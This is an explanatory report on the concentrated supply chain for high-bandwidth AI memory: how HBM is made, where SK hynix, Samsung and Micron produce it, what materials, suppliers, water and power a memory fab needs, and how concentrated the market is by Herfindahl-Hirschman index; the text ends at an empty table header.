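# The Concentrated Supply Chain for Advanced Memory and Where AI Hardware Can Be Built

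## What advanced memory is, who makes it and where

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several chips stacked on top of one another, with wires running vertically through the stack. Almost every leading AI processor has HBM beside it in the same package. Three companies make nearly all of the world's supply: the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, and the American company Micron Technology. Their factories depend on hundreds of suppliers of materials, equipment and services.

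Governments take an interest in this supply chain for two reasons. One is resilience, the ability to keep producing or recover quickly when supply is interrupted. The other is compute governance, which means influencing AI development by limiting, tracking or allocating the hardware it runs on. These aims are in tension because having only three makers weakens resilience but makes compute governance easier.

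### Why an AI processor needs memory beside it

The chips in an HBM stack are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second, and loses its data when the power goes off.

Ordinary DRAM is too slow for most large AI systems. When a language model writes text, the processor must fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory for each new word or fragment of a word, and it does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. Handling many users' requests together lets one fetch serve several requests, but this helps only up to a point. A faster processor would spend more time waiting for data. The industry calls this bottleneck the "memory wall". SK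 hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share offering, describes it as a limit on how fast data can reach an AI accelerator, the finished package that holds the processor and its HBM.

Memory can move more data per second by using faster wires or more of them, and HBM relies mainly on more wires. DDR, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, carries 64 bits at a time on a standard channel. William Blair's *Total Recall*, a piece of investor research, puts an HBM interface at 16 times that width, or 1,024 bits. HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, doubles the width to 2,048 bits, with each connection running at more than 11 gigabits per second. One HBM4 stack therefore delivers about 2.8 terabytes per second, enough to read out a 36-gigabyte stack in 13 milliseconds. A 64-bit channel with equally fast wires would need 32 times as long, a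 little over 0.4 seconds.

That many wires will not fit across a circuit board, and long wires waste power. The memory therefore goes into the processor's package, where the wires can be very short and densely packed.

Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The older H200 had 141. The B300's memory is in eight stacks of twelve 3-gigabyte dies (a die is one chip cut from a wafer), so each accelerator contains 96 DRAM dies, plus a base die at the bottom of each stack that connects the memory above it to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from roughly half of the four leading US chip designers' component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

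### From wafer to accelerator

Production begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers. DRAM wafers are silicon discs 12 inches across. Machines lay down materials in layers, print circuit patterns on them, etch parts away, implant impurities, and repeat. SK hynix puts the number of steps at several hundred. A dust particle or a flawed mask (the stencil for a pattern) can ruin a die, so makers track their yield, the share of dies that work. HBM dies also need through-silicon vias, vertical connections through the chip that ordinary DRAM doesn't have.

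The base die is closer to a processor than to memory. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own 4-nanometre production line, according to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Micron also makes its own, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, so its stacks depend on Taiwan before they leave Korea.

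Next, a packaging plant thins the wafers, cuts out the dies, stacks and joins them on top of a base die, and tests the result. Heat and warping are the main difficulties, and small failure rates compound. If each of twelve joins succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole stack succeeds about 89 percent of the time (0.99¹²), and about one stack in nine is wasted along with the good dies inside it.

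A working stack still has to pass qualification, the testing a customer does before approving a product for volume use. Qualification can delay even the market leader. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce found in June 2026 that SK hynix had trouble with the data signals of its HBM4. Customer approval was delayed, and full volume production moved to the third quarter.

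The third stage is final packaging, which joins finished HBM stacks and processor dies into one accelerator. Memory makers mostly leave this stage to other companies. TSMC does most of it, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) that places the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them.

A shortage at any stage can hold back the others. Epoch AI identifies final packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and HBM became the main shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. While HBM is scarce, more packaging lines would produce few extra accelerators.

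### The three makers and their sites

SK hynix reports a 56.4 percent share of HBM revenue for the first quarter of 2026, citing the research firm IDC. For the second quarter, Counterpoint Research estimates shares of 50 percent for SK hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron, which add up to 101 because of rounding (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung had 15 percent. Samsung gained share largely by shipping its newest products to big customers.

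Samsung may have moved ahead by the third quarter. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the quarter at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, 권 reports. I would hesitate to conclude from this estimate alone that the leader has changed. Bernstein worked from Korean export statistics by region, and its growth rates imply that the two firms were already nearly level in the second quarter, whereas Counterpoint put SK hynix's HBM business that quarter at one and a half times the size of Samsung's.

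Part of the apparent overtaking therefore comes from the counting method. The bank UBS expects a near tie in 2027, with Samsung shipping 41 percent of HBM, measured in bits, and SK hynix 39 percent.

The same three firms lead the wider DRAM market in a different order. The table below shows TrendForce's market shares for the third quarter of 2026, as reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Smaller makers, including China's CXMT and Taiwan's Nanya, hold the remaining 13 percent or so.

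| Maker | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | DRAM wafers | HBM stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | 28.7% | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea; Wuxi, China | Icheon and Cheongju |
| Samsung | 33% | 37.8% | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | South Chungcheong province, South Korea |
| Micron | 18% | 20.6% | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung and Taoyuan, Taiwan; Manassas, Virginia | Taichung; Singapore from 2027 |

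Not every DRAM fab in the table supplies HBM. SK hynix's HBM comes from its Korean sites. These include M15X, a new fab in Cheongju that received its first wafers in early 2026 and mainly makes HBM and other high-performance DRAM. Micron's Virginia fab makes older kinds of memory for cars and industrial equipment.

By Counterpoint's figures, about five-sixths of HBM revenue goes to two companies that make and stack their dies in South Korea. Their sites are all south or south-east of Seoul, within roughly 100 kilometres of one another. The third company, Micron, does not use Korean plants for its HBM and depends on Japan and Taiwan instead.

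### HBM's use of wafers and the 2026 shortage

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same fabs, and HBM takes far more wafers to produce the same number of bits. In December 2025 Micron put the ratio at three to one against DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs, and it expects the ratio to rise with each generation. By June 2026 S&P Global (2026) was reporting a Micron executive's figure of more than three to one.

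HBM needs more wafers than DDR5 to deliver the same number of bits, for two reasons. Its vertical connections and wide interfaces take up room on the die, so fewer bits fit on a wafer. A smaller share of those bits then reaches customers, because the dies are harder to make and a failed stack wastes the good dies in it. The makers do not publish figures for either effect, but two made-up fractions show how they combine. If an HBM wafer held half as many bits as a DDR5 wafer, and the share reaching customers were two-thirds of DDR5's, HBM would need 1 ÷ (½ × ⅔) = 3 times as many wafers per bit delivered. At a ratio of three to one, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 use wafers that could have made 864 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

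By 2026 demand had outrun supply for nearly every kind of memory. Cloud companies wanted both HBM and large amounts of ordinary server DRAM, makers gave those orders priority, and PC and phone manufacturers got less. DRAM revenue passed $192 billion in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), compared with Gartner's total of $143 billion for all of 2025. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80 percent and long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, *SK Hynix's record quarter...*, 2026). Micron's managers expect supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and see no point at which it catches up with demand. Customers have already committed to more than 75 percent of the company's 2027 output, according to *美光电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of its September earnings call. Prices are rising more slowly. TrendForce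 forecasts an increase of 15 to 20 percent for DRAM including HBM in the fourth quarter, limited partly by long-term contracts that now cap the price of about half of all purchases.

The shortage appears to have eroded HBM's price advantage over ordinary DRAM. In 2025, by Gartner's estimate, HBM cost more than five times as much per gigabyte. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area, a wafer of HBM then earned about 1.7 times as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. But Gartner also forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would roughly triple in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If HBM prices rose by a fifth over the same period, HBM would cost only about twice as much per gigabyte, and a wafer of it would earn a third less than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The one-fifth rise is an assumption, but the direction of the change fits what the companies have done and said. When its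 HBM4 ran late, SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM, by TrendForce's account. Micron told investors that steep price rises for 2027 had narrowed the gap in gross margin between HBM and conventional DRAM. HBM output therefore depends on how makers allocate their wafers as well as on how many fabs they have.

### Three locations that people often confuse

Companies may make memory, assemble accelerators and run data centres in different places, so knowing one location reveals little about the others. A typical stack might start as wafers in Icheon, go to Taiwan for final packaging and end up in a server in Virginia. The routes are also changing. 권 reports that Malaysia took 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, though this customs figure doesn't show whether plants there package the stacks or pass them on.

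Sales figures can also mislead about where memory is made. SK hynix booked 64.7 percent of its revenue through its American sales offices in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.3 percent through Korean ones, yet it had no factory in the United States. Its planned Indiana plant, due to open in the second half of 2028, will package HBM using DRAM wafers made elsewhere.

Data centres face different constraints, chiefly electricity and grid connections. Marciniak (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that data centres' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024. Marciniak also describes west London, where data centres had helped to use up the local grid's capacity and some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Neither place makes HBM or needs to,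 because finished accelerators are small and valuable enough to fly anywhere.

A developer can build a data centre far from any fab, but only with hardware that the supply chain has already delivered. Being close to a fab gives little advantage. Micron's plant in Manassas is in one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, but the accelerators in those data centres use memory from Asia.

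## Listing what a memory fab needs

A memory fab needs far more than the finished hardware, electricity and cooling that a data centre needs, and memory makers do not publish a full list. The best way to compile one is to follow a wafer through the plant and record, at each step, the material that touches the wafer, the machine that does the work, whatever the machine uses up, and whatever takes the waste away. Each entry should also give the purity the fab requires, the supplier, and the location of the supplier's plant. The supplier's nationality is a poor guide to that location. UP Chemical, for example, makes deposition chemicals in South Korea but belongs to a Chinese group.

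### From bare silicon to a finished DRAM wafer

The wafer arrives as a disc of silicon about three-quarters of a millimetre thick. Its maker melts very pure silicon in a quartz crucible, pulls out a cylindrical single crystal, then slices it and polishes the slices. Wafers are SK hynix's most expensive raw material, at about 10 percent of its cost of sales.

The fab builds the circuit in layers, repeating much the same cycle dozens of times. A machine first deposits a thin film. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto it. A developer washes away part of the resist, and gases etch the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Acids and solvents then clean the wafer. Some layers also need polishing, because the scanner's depth of focus is too shallow to print fine patterns on a bumpy surface.

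The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced older scanners. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners. A DRAM fab uses them for a handful of layers and prints the rest with older machines, which need different resists. A single entry for "photoresist" on a list of supplies therefore covers many separate products.

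The capacitors that hold the data put unusual demands on a memory fab. They have to be narrow to fit, so makers build them very tall to hold enough charge. One common method runs as follows:

1. Fluorine-based gases etch deep, narrow holes in a thick layer of silicon oxide.
2. A deposition machine lines the holes with titanium nitride, which forms one electrode.
3. Hydrofluoric acid (hydrogen fluoride dissolved in water) removes the surrounding oxide and leaves the electrodes standing.
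4. Another machine coats them with an insulator, usually containing zirconium or hafnium, and then adds the second electrode.

The coatings come from precursors, chemicals that reach the wafer as vapour and react on its surface to form a solid film. Each coating must be even from the top of the capacitor to the bottom. The precursor therefore has to get into very narrow gaps before it reacts, so a fab can't simply swap one zirconium compound for another.

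Purity matters because a few stray metal atoms can let charge leak out of a cell. Suppliers express purity as a number of nines. Hydrogen fluoride at 99.9 percent, or three nines, is an ordinary industrial chemical. The purest grades sold to fabs have twelve nines, with a billion times less impurity, although suppliers usually count only certain contaminants, mainly metals. Hydrogen fluoride is easy to make but hard to purify, and hard to bottle and ship without contaminating it again.

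Memory makers rarely disclose who supplies which step, and each fab sets its own limits, so the table below shows established suppliers and typical requirements. No single fab buys from all of these suppliers.

| Step | What the inputs do | Typical purity or precision | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wafer | Provides the crystal on which the fab builds the circuit | Silicon feedstock with about eleven nines | Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumco (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); SK Siltron (South Korea); Siltronic (Germany) |
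| Photoresist | Records the pattern and shields parts of the film from etching | Each metal below about one part per billion, and lower for EUV | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm (Japan); Dongjin Semichem (South Korea) |
| Mask blanks | Become the masks that carry each layer's pattern | Almost no defects, even tens of nanometres across | Hoya, AGC (Japan) |
| Scanners and coating machines | Project the pattern; apply and develop the resist | Layers aligned to within a few nanometres | Scanners: ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan), older types only. Coating: Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
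| Dry etching | Fluorine, chlorine and bromine gases cut the film | Four to six nines | Gases: Resonac, Kanto Denka Kogyo (Japan); SK Specialty (South Korea). Machines: Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Hydrofluoric acid removes oxide; other acids, peroxide and solvents remove residue | Metals in parts per trillion; up to twelve nines for hydrogen fluoride | Chemicals: Stella Chemifa, Morita Chemical (Japan); Soulbrain (South Korea). Machines: Screen (Japan); Semes (South Korea) |
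| Deposition | Precursors leave insulating and conducting films | About six nines, counting metals | Precursors: Adeka (Japan); Merck KGaA (Germany); Air Liquide (France); UP Chemical (South Korea). Machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Kokusai Electric, Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Implantation | Boron, phosphorus or arsenic changes how the silicon conducts | Dose accurate to about one percent | Gases: Entegris (US). Machines: Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) |
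| Polishing | Slurry and pads flatten the surface | Almost no oversized particles, which would scratch the wafer | Slurry and pads: Entegris, Qnity (US); Resonac, Fujimi (Japan). Machines: Applied Materials (US); Ebara (Japan) |
| Inspection | Finds defects and measures the layers | Nanometres or less | KLA (US); Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |

The list also needs quantities. Micron plans four DRAM fabs at Clay, near Syracuse, New York. Its engineers used data from Micron's plants in Boise and Taiwan to estimate the chemicals each fab would store, for the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). Excluding one entry, the estimates for each fab total about 650,000 gallons of acids, alkalis, solvents and peroxide, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool, and about 465 tonnes of gases in cylinders and larger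 containers.

The remaining entry is 13.5 million gallons of corrosive liquids, stored in tank containers. A tank container usually holds around 6,000 gallons, so each fab would need space for more than 2,000 of them. The figure may be a year's consumption or a mistake, and anyone using these estimates to plan another site should check it first.

Micron expects at least eight of its chemicals, including silane, chlorine and hydrogen fluoride, to fall under federal accident-prevention rules. It would have to model the worst possible release and share its emergency plans with local responders. A site therefore needs permission to store these chemicals as well as a supplier.

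### From wafers to stacks

For HBM, the fab also etches holes for the vertical connections, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper from a plating bath. Additives in the bath make the copper grow from the bottom up. Without them, the top of the hole would close first and trap an empty space inside.

The plant then has to make the wafer much thinner. The industry standard limits an HBM4 stack to about 775 micrometres, the thickness of one new wafer. Twelve memory dies and a base die must fit within that height, so each has less than 60 micrometres on average, including the joint. Silicon that thin bends and cracks easily, so the plant glues the wafer to a rigid carrier before grinding it and removes the carrier afterwards. The glue must withstand heat and chemicals and still come off cleanly.

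The makers join the dies in different ways. SK hynix stacks them, melts the solder in all the joints at once, and fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound, which must flow into very small spaces without leaving bubbles. Samsung and Micron have mostly put a film between each pair of dies and pressed them together with heat, which requires a film that softens and hardens at the right moments. A list for SK hynix would therefore be wrong for Samsung at this step, even though both companies sell stacks to the same standard.

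The mineral filler in the moulding compound must contain very little uranium or thorium, because traces of either element emit alpha particles, which can flip bits in nearby memory cells. Suppliers have to find or refine fillers that are pure enough.

| Step | What the inputs do | Typical purity or precision | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical connections | Gases cut deep holes; a plating bath fills them with copper | No gaps in the copper | Machines: Lam Research, Applied Materials (US). Plating chemicals: Element Solutions, Qnity (US) |
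| Thinning and cutting | Grinding wheels and saws; carriers and removable glue support the wafer | Thickness even to about a micrometre | Grinders and saws: Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan). Carrier bonding: EV Group (Austria). Glue: Brewer Science (US) |
| Bonding | Solder, heat and pressure join the dies; film fills the gaps in one method | Dies aligned to within a few micrometres | Machines: Hanmi Semiconductor, Hanwha Semitech, Semes (South Korea); ASMPT (Singapore). Film: Resonac (Japan) |
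| Moulding | Compound protects the stack, stiffens it and carries heat away | Very low uranium and thorium | Compound: Namics, Resonac (Japan). Machines: Towa (Japan) |
| Testing | Needles touch each die; testers check data, speed and power | Thousands of contacts at once | Testers: Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (US). Needle cards: FormFactor (US); Micronics Japan (Japan) |

The base die is harder to list. SK hynix buys it from TSMC as a single part for HBM4, but TSMC needs its own scanners, resists, gases, water and electricity to make it, and many of these come from the companies in the first table. A shortage of a widely used etching gas could therefore affect SK hynix twice, through its own fabs and through TSMC's.

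Samsung and Micron make their own base dies, so their lists already include the inputs for those dies. This makes their lists look longer than SK hynix's, though the total work behind a stack is similar. To compare the three companies properly, the base die should have its own list for each.

### Water, electricity and gases

Nearly every wet step ends with a rinse in ultrapure water. A treatment plant removes minerals, organic matter, dissolved gas and particles until the water barely conducts electricity. Water this pure readily picks up material from pipes and tanks, so the fab makes it on site and keeps it moving. The main builders of these systems include Kurita, Organo and Nomura Micro Science of Japan and Veolia of France.

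Unusually detailed estimates are available of what Micron's New York site, a large memory campus, would use. The U.S. Department of Commerce published the electricity, water and wastewater figures below. Average power is the annual electricity divided by 8,760 hours.

| Fabs in operation | Electricity per year | Average power | Fresh water per day | Industrial wastewater per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
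| 1 | 3,261 GWh | 0.37 GW | 7.85 million gallons | 8.7 million gallons |
| 2 | 6,925 GWh | 0.79 GW | 17.4 million gallons | 16.5 million gallons |
| 3 | 11,042 GWh | 1.26 GW | 30.3 million gallons | 23.6 million gallons |
| 4 | 15,674 GWh | 1.79 GW | 48 million gallons | 33.5 million gallons |

These are draft figures from June 2025. The federal office that funds chip plants completed the final version on December 16, 2025, and has made its decision on it, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. Construction Dive reports that the final version moved the first fab's opening from 2028 to 2030. The number of fabs is therefore a better guide to demand than the years in the draft.

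At full operation, the four fabs would use 48 million gallons of fresh water a day, or about 182,000 tonnes. The local water authority now supplies an average of 36 million gallons a day to all its customers. Existing waterworks could serve the first two fabs with minor upgrades, but the other two would require larger works and a new limit on withdrawals from Lake Ontario. The four fabs would also use more electricity than all existing customers in that part of the state's grid used in 2023, and slightly more than that area's entire surplus that year.

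The fourth fab would add 17.7 million gallons of fresh water a day to the campus's needs, more than twice the first fab's 7.85 million. Newer processes with more steps could explain part of the rise. The estimates also count some recycled municipal water, and if that supply did not grow with the campus, later fabs would have to draw more from the lake. Dividing the total by four would overstate the first fab's needs and understate the last fab's. Micron also hopes to receive up to 12 million gallons a day of additional recycled water, which is not in the table.

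Early estimates of water use can be far too low. Micron first expected to need about 20 million gallons a day but had raised the figure to 48 million by the summer after it announced the project, according to WRVO's *Micron estimates needing up to 48 million gallons of water a day* (2023).

Wastewater needs a separate plant and a separate permit. NYSDEC (2026), New York's environmental regulator, describes an application to raise the permitted discharge into the Oneida River from 10 million to 30.8 million gallons a day for the first two fabs. The increase of 20.8 million is a quarter more than the 16.5 million in the draft estimate. Treatment plants are normally designed with some capacity above their expected flow, which may explain the difference.

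Production tools would use 41 percent of the campus's electricity. Air conditioning and water treatment would use another 31 percent, nitrogen and other gas systems 24 percent, and offices and everything else 4 percent. More efficient tools would reduce only their own part of this electricity use, unless they also needed less clean air, water or gas.

The size of a fab's cleanroom, the filtered space where wafers travel between tools, gives a rough estimate of how much power a fab at another site would need. ConstructConnect puts the cleanroom in each Micron fab at 600,000 square feet. At that size, average power would be about 7 kilowatts per square metre for the first fab alone and 8 for the full campus. A fab elsewhere with 50,000 square metres of similar cleanroom would need 350 to 400 megawatts on average, and a larger grid connection to cover peaks.

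Kwon (2026) reports in *"팹만 지어선 안 된다"…800조 반도체 투자에 글로벌 소부장 유치전* that Samsung and SK hynix each intend to build two memory fabs in the south-west of South Korea, where the regional government is offering them more than 650,000 tonnes of water a day and 6.3 gigawatts of power. Both figures are about three and a half times Micron's, which are also for four fabs. The Korean fabs may be larger, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference because the region is advertising the most it could supply, while the Micron figures are estimates of actual use.

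Fabs also use large amounts of nitrogen to keep air and moisture away from wafers and chemicals. A gas company, typically Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products or Taiyo Nippon Sanso, usually separates it from the air in a plant beside the fab. Fabs also need helium, which carries heat away from wafers during etching. Air contains too little helium to be worth extracting, so gas companies get it from certain natural gas fields, chiefly in the United States and Qatar, and a new site must have it shipped in. Samsung Electronics (2026) includes helium capture among its measures for reusing materials.

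### Services, spare parts and waste

The inside of an etching or deposition machine slowly collects the same films and residues as the wafers. Flakes can fall off and ruin dies, so technicians regularly replace the affected parts with clean ones. Specialist firms, such as KoMiCo in South Korea and Ultra Clean in the United States, strip the dirty parts, restore their protective coatings and send them back. Parts that touch the plasma also wear away, so a fab needs a steady supply of new quartz, silicon and ceramic rings, as well as seals, valves and pump parts.

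Machine makers keep engineers at or near their customers' fabs to install the machines, find faults and update software, often with methods and parts that only the maker has. A fab that buys a scanner from ASML will also depend on the company to service it for years, which a count of purchased machines doesn't show.

Waste equipment belongs on the list because a failed exhaust unit can halt production, just as a missing gas can. Micron plans to fit deposition and dry-etching tools with automatic interlocks. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, these stop a deposition tool from running when its exhaust treatment is down. The plant also needs licensed firms to remove used solvents and other hazardous waste. Micron intends to keep solvents containing PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorine chemicals, out of its wastewater and send them off-site for treatment.

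### Where SK hynix buys its materials and machines

SK hynix told American investors before its July 2026 share offering that it buys most of its raw materials, including wafers, from suppliers in South Korea, Japan and the United States. The other materials include chemicals, gases and metals such as titanium and aluminium for the fab, and circuit boards, gold wire and tape for packaging. The company has signed multi-year agreements with its main materials suppliers, and is trying to buy from more places abroad and to buy more in South Korea.

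SK hynix says that it does not depend on any one supplier for a substantial portion of its raw materials, and that it can generally find alternatives for the main ones. It could still depend on a single supplier for an essential material on which it spends very little. If SK hynix bought a special moulding compound from only one firm, for example, losing that supply could stop HBM production even if the compound were a tiny fraction of its materials bill. SK hynix acknowledges part of this problem, warning that advanced packaging materials may have fewer suppliers than those for ordinary memory, and that rising HBM demand could bring delays and higher prices.

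SK hynix buys its key equipment from a small group of Dutch, American and Japanese companies. The same three countries appear at most of the wafer steps in the first table, but South Korean companies make many of the bonding machines used for stacking. Lee (2026) reports in *US, Japan emerge as Korean chipmakers' production bases amid AI boom* that SK hynix is considering Japan for production partly because of the country's equipment and materials suppliers, including Tokyo Electron.

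When demand is high, key tools can take more than a year to arrive, so SK hynix reserves delivery slots early and keeps in constant contact with the tool manufacturers. It has to guess at future demand because it generally plans its purchases at the end of each year from customers' non-binding forecasts. If it waits for firm orders, the tools may arrive too late to fill them.

The company keeps water storage tanks and back-up power, but temporary power cuts have still caused minor disruptions. Back-up systems usually protect the most sensitive equipment first, and even a short interruption can spoil wafers that are inside a machine.

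### How many suppliers?

A memory maker plausibly has hundreds of direct suppliers, as people often say. The tables above list 52 companies, and they leave out most of the smaller firms, the builders, and nearly all the services. The makers' own counts range much more widely because each count measures something different.

| Samsung's count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 64 | Members of the chip division's partner council in 2026 |
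| 112 | Companies on the supplier list it published in 2025 |
| 122 | First-tier suppliers that outside inspectors checked |
| 2,473 | All suppliers to the whole company |

The smallest number comes from Digital Today (2026), which covered the council's annual meeting. Membership shows a close relationship with Samsung's chip business, but a company can supply that business without joining. Jiang and Wang report 112 in *Samsung updates 2025 supplier list, signals strategic shift in displays*. Seven companies had left the list since 2024 and six had joined, so the total fell by only one even though more than a tenth of the names changed.

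The two larger figures come from Samsung Electronics. Its total of 2,473 suppliers covers phones, televisions and home appliances as well as chips. It includes suppliers of equipment, parts and raw materials, and contractors for outsourced work, repairs and construction. The chip division earned 41 percent of the two divisions' combined revenue in 2025. If suppliers were divided in the same proportion, about 1,000 would supply the chip division. There is no strong reason to think they are, and the division also makes flash memory and processors. Still, by this rough calculation, a broad count for Samsung's memory business could be in the high hundreds.

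SK hynix has its own ways of grouping suppliers. Its partner council has subcommittees for materials, components and equipment, among others. For its environmental and labour checks, it asks every first-tier supplier to assess itself every two years, and plans on-site assessments only for suppliers it considers high-risk or critical. There is no public count of the suppliers in either grouping.

The number of suppliers depends most on how many tiers are counted. A first-tier supplier sells directly to the memory maker, a second-tier supplier sells to a first-tier supplier, and so on. Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV scanners, is second-tier because it sells to ASML. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, so counting two tiers takes the total into the thousands, even after removing duplicates. Samsung's outside inspections reached only 39 second-tier suppliers, and such inspections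 reveal nothing about most of the companies further back.

Hydrogen fluoride shows why a fab's indirect suppliers matter. Miners dig up fluorspar, a chemical plant turns it into crude hydrogen fluoride, and a specialist purifies it for the fab. A fab that buys from two purifiers has two first-tier suppliers, but an accident at a single chemical plant could cut off both if they buy their crude hydrogen fluoride there.

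The count also depends on what the compiler treats as one supplier. Applied Materials appears in five rows of the tables, and Resonac sells etching gas, polishing slurry, bonding film and moulding compound. Kwon describes how Kurita's Korean unit was formed by merging two businesses, one that sold water-treatment chemicals and one that provided equipment and maintenance. After the merger, a customer of both had one fewer supplier on paper but still needed the same goods and services.

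Anyone planning a new fab or preparing for a supply interruption should list each approved product separately for each plant that makes it. A fab that has qualified an acid from a supplier's Japanese plant will normally test it again before accepting the same acid from that supplier's new plant in Texas. Separate entries show whether the fab can use a second source immediately or would have to qualify it first.

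## Measuring how concentrated the supply is

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred suppliers scores 100. Competition authorities use the index to review mergers, and the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

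Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts the makers' shares of HBM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 57 percent for SK hynix, 22 for Samsung and 21 for Micron. The index is therefore:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, in this case 2.4. Three equal-sized suppliers would score 3,333, so the HBM index can't fall below that until a fourth supplier enters the market.

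### Companies, countries and plants

The score is higher when the same shares are grouped by the makers' home country. SK hynix and Samsung together had 79 percent and Micron had 21, so the index is 79² + 21² = 6,682. The table gives both scores for five quarters, with those for the last quarter adjusted for rounding in the shares.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI by company | HHI by home country |
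|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,762 | 6,682 |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 4,106 | 6,682 |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 4,174 | 6,682 |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,246 | 6,682 |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,836 | 7,071 |

Over the year, Samsung took share from both SK hynix and Micron, which made the market less concentrated by company but more concentrated by country. The change slightly helped buyers worried about one company's production problems and slightly hurt governments worried about dependence on South Korea.

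Counting by the location of the wafer plants gives a third result. Micron is American, but its HBM wafers come from Japan and Taiwan, so the American share falls to zero. If Micron split its 21 percent evenly between the two countries, the index for late 2025 would be 79² + 10.5² + 10.5², or about 6,462. If it all came from one country, the index would be 6,682 again. The index barely changes, but the list of countries does, and assessing whether the United States could make HBM in a crisis requires that list.

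Even this count is rough, because it uses revenue as a proxy for wafers. 권 reports that Samsung's HBM exports in September 2026 were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK hynix's. This shows that revenue and physical output can diverge, though it doesn't mean Samsung's prices were four times as high. The count also covers only the memory dies. As HBM4 replaces older generations, more of SK hynix's stacks will contain a base die from Taiwan, so a plant count without base dies will increasingly understate the dependence on Taiwan.

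Measuring concentration by site can understate the risk, because sites in the same country can fail together. If each maker divided its HBM wafers evenly between two sites, the index for late 2025 would fall to 2,087, about the same as for a market with five equal suppliers. But the South Korean sites share one national power grid, which has no connection to any other country's, and Micron's two Taiwanese sites share a grid and are on the same earthquake-prone island. A failure of the Korean grid could interrupt 79 percent of supply, however many sites SK hynix and Samsung had there.

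The right unit for measuring concentration is whatever a single event could shut down. For a fire, that is usually one site. For a strike or a design fault, it is a company, and for a grid failure or an export ban, it is a country.

### How memory compares with the rest of the chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for markets along the AI supply chain, from language models down to minerals, using figures available in July 2026. The paper focuses on chokepoints, which are inputs with few sources and no quick substitute. It defines each market around a single production step that buyers can't easily avoid.

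When a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu counts them in the market total but does not square their combined share, which makes each score a lower bound. For example, TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging gives a score of 8,100, but the score would be 8,200 if one rival held the other 10 percent. Akimitsu also labels each figure by the quality of its evidence: measured directly, derived from measurements, modelled from stated assumptions, or a proxy for something nobody has measured.

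| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
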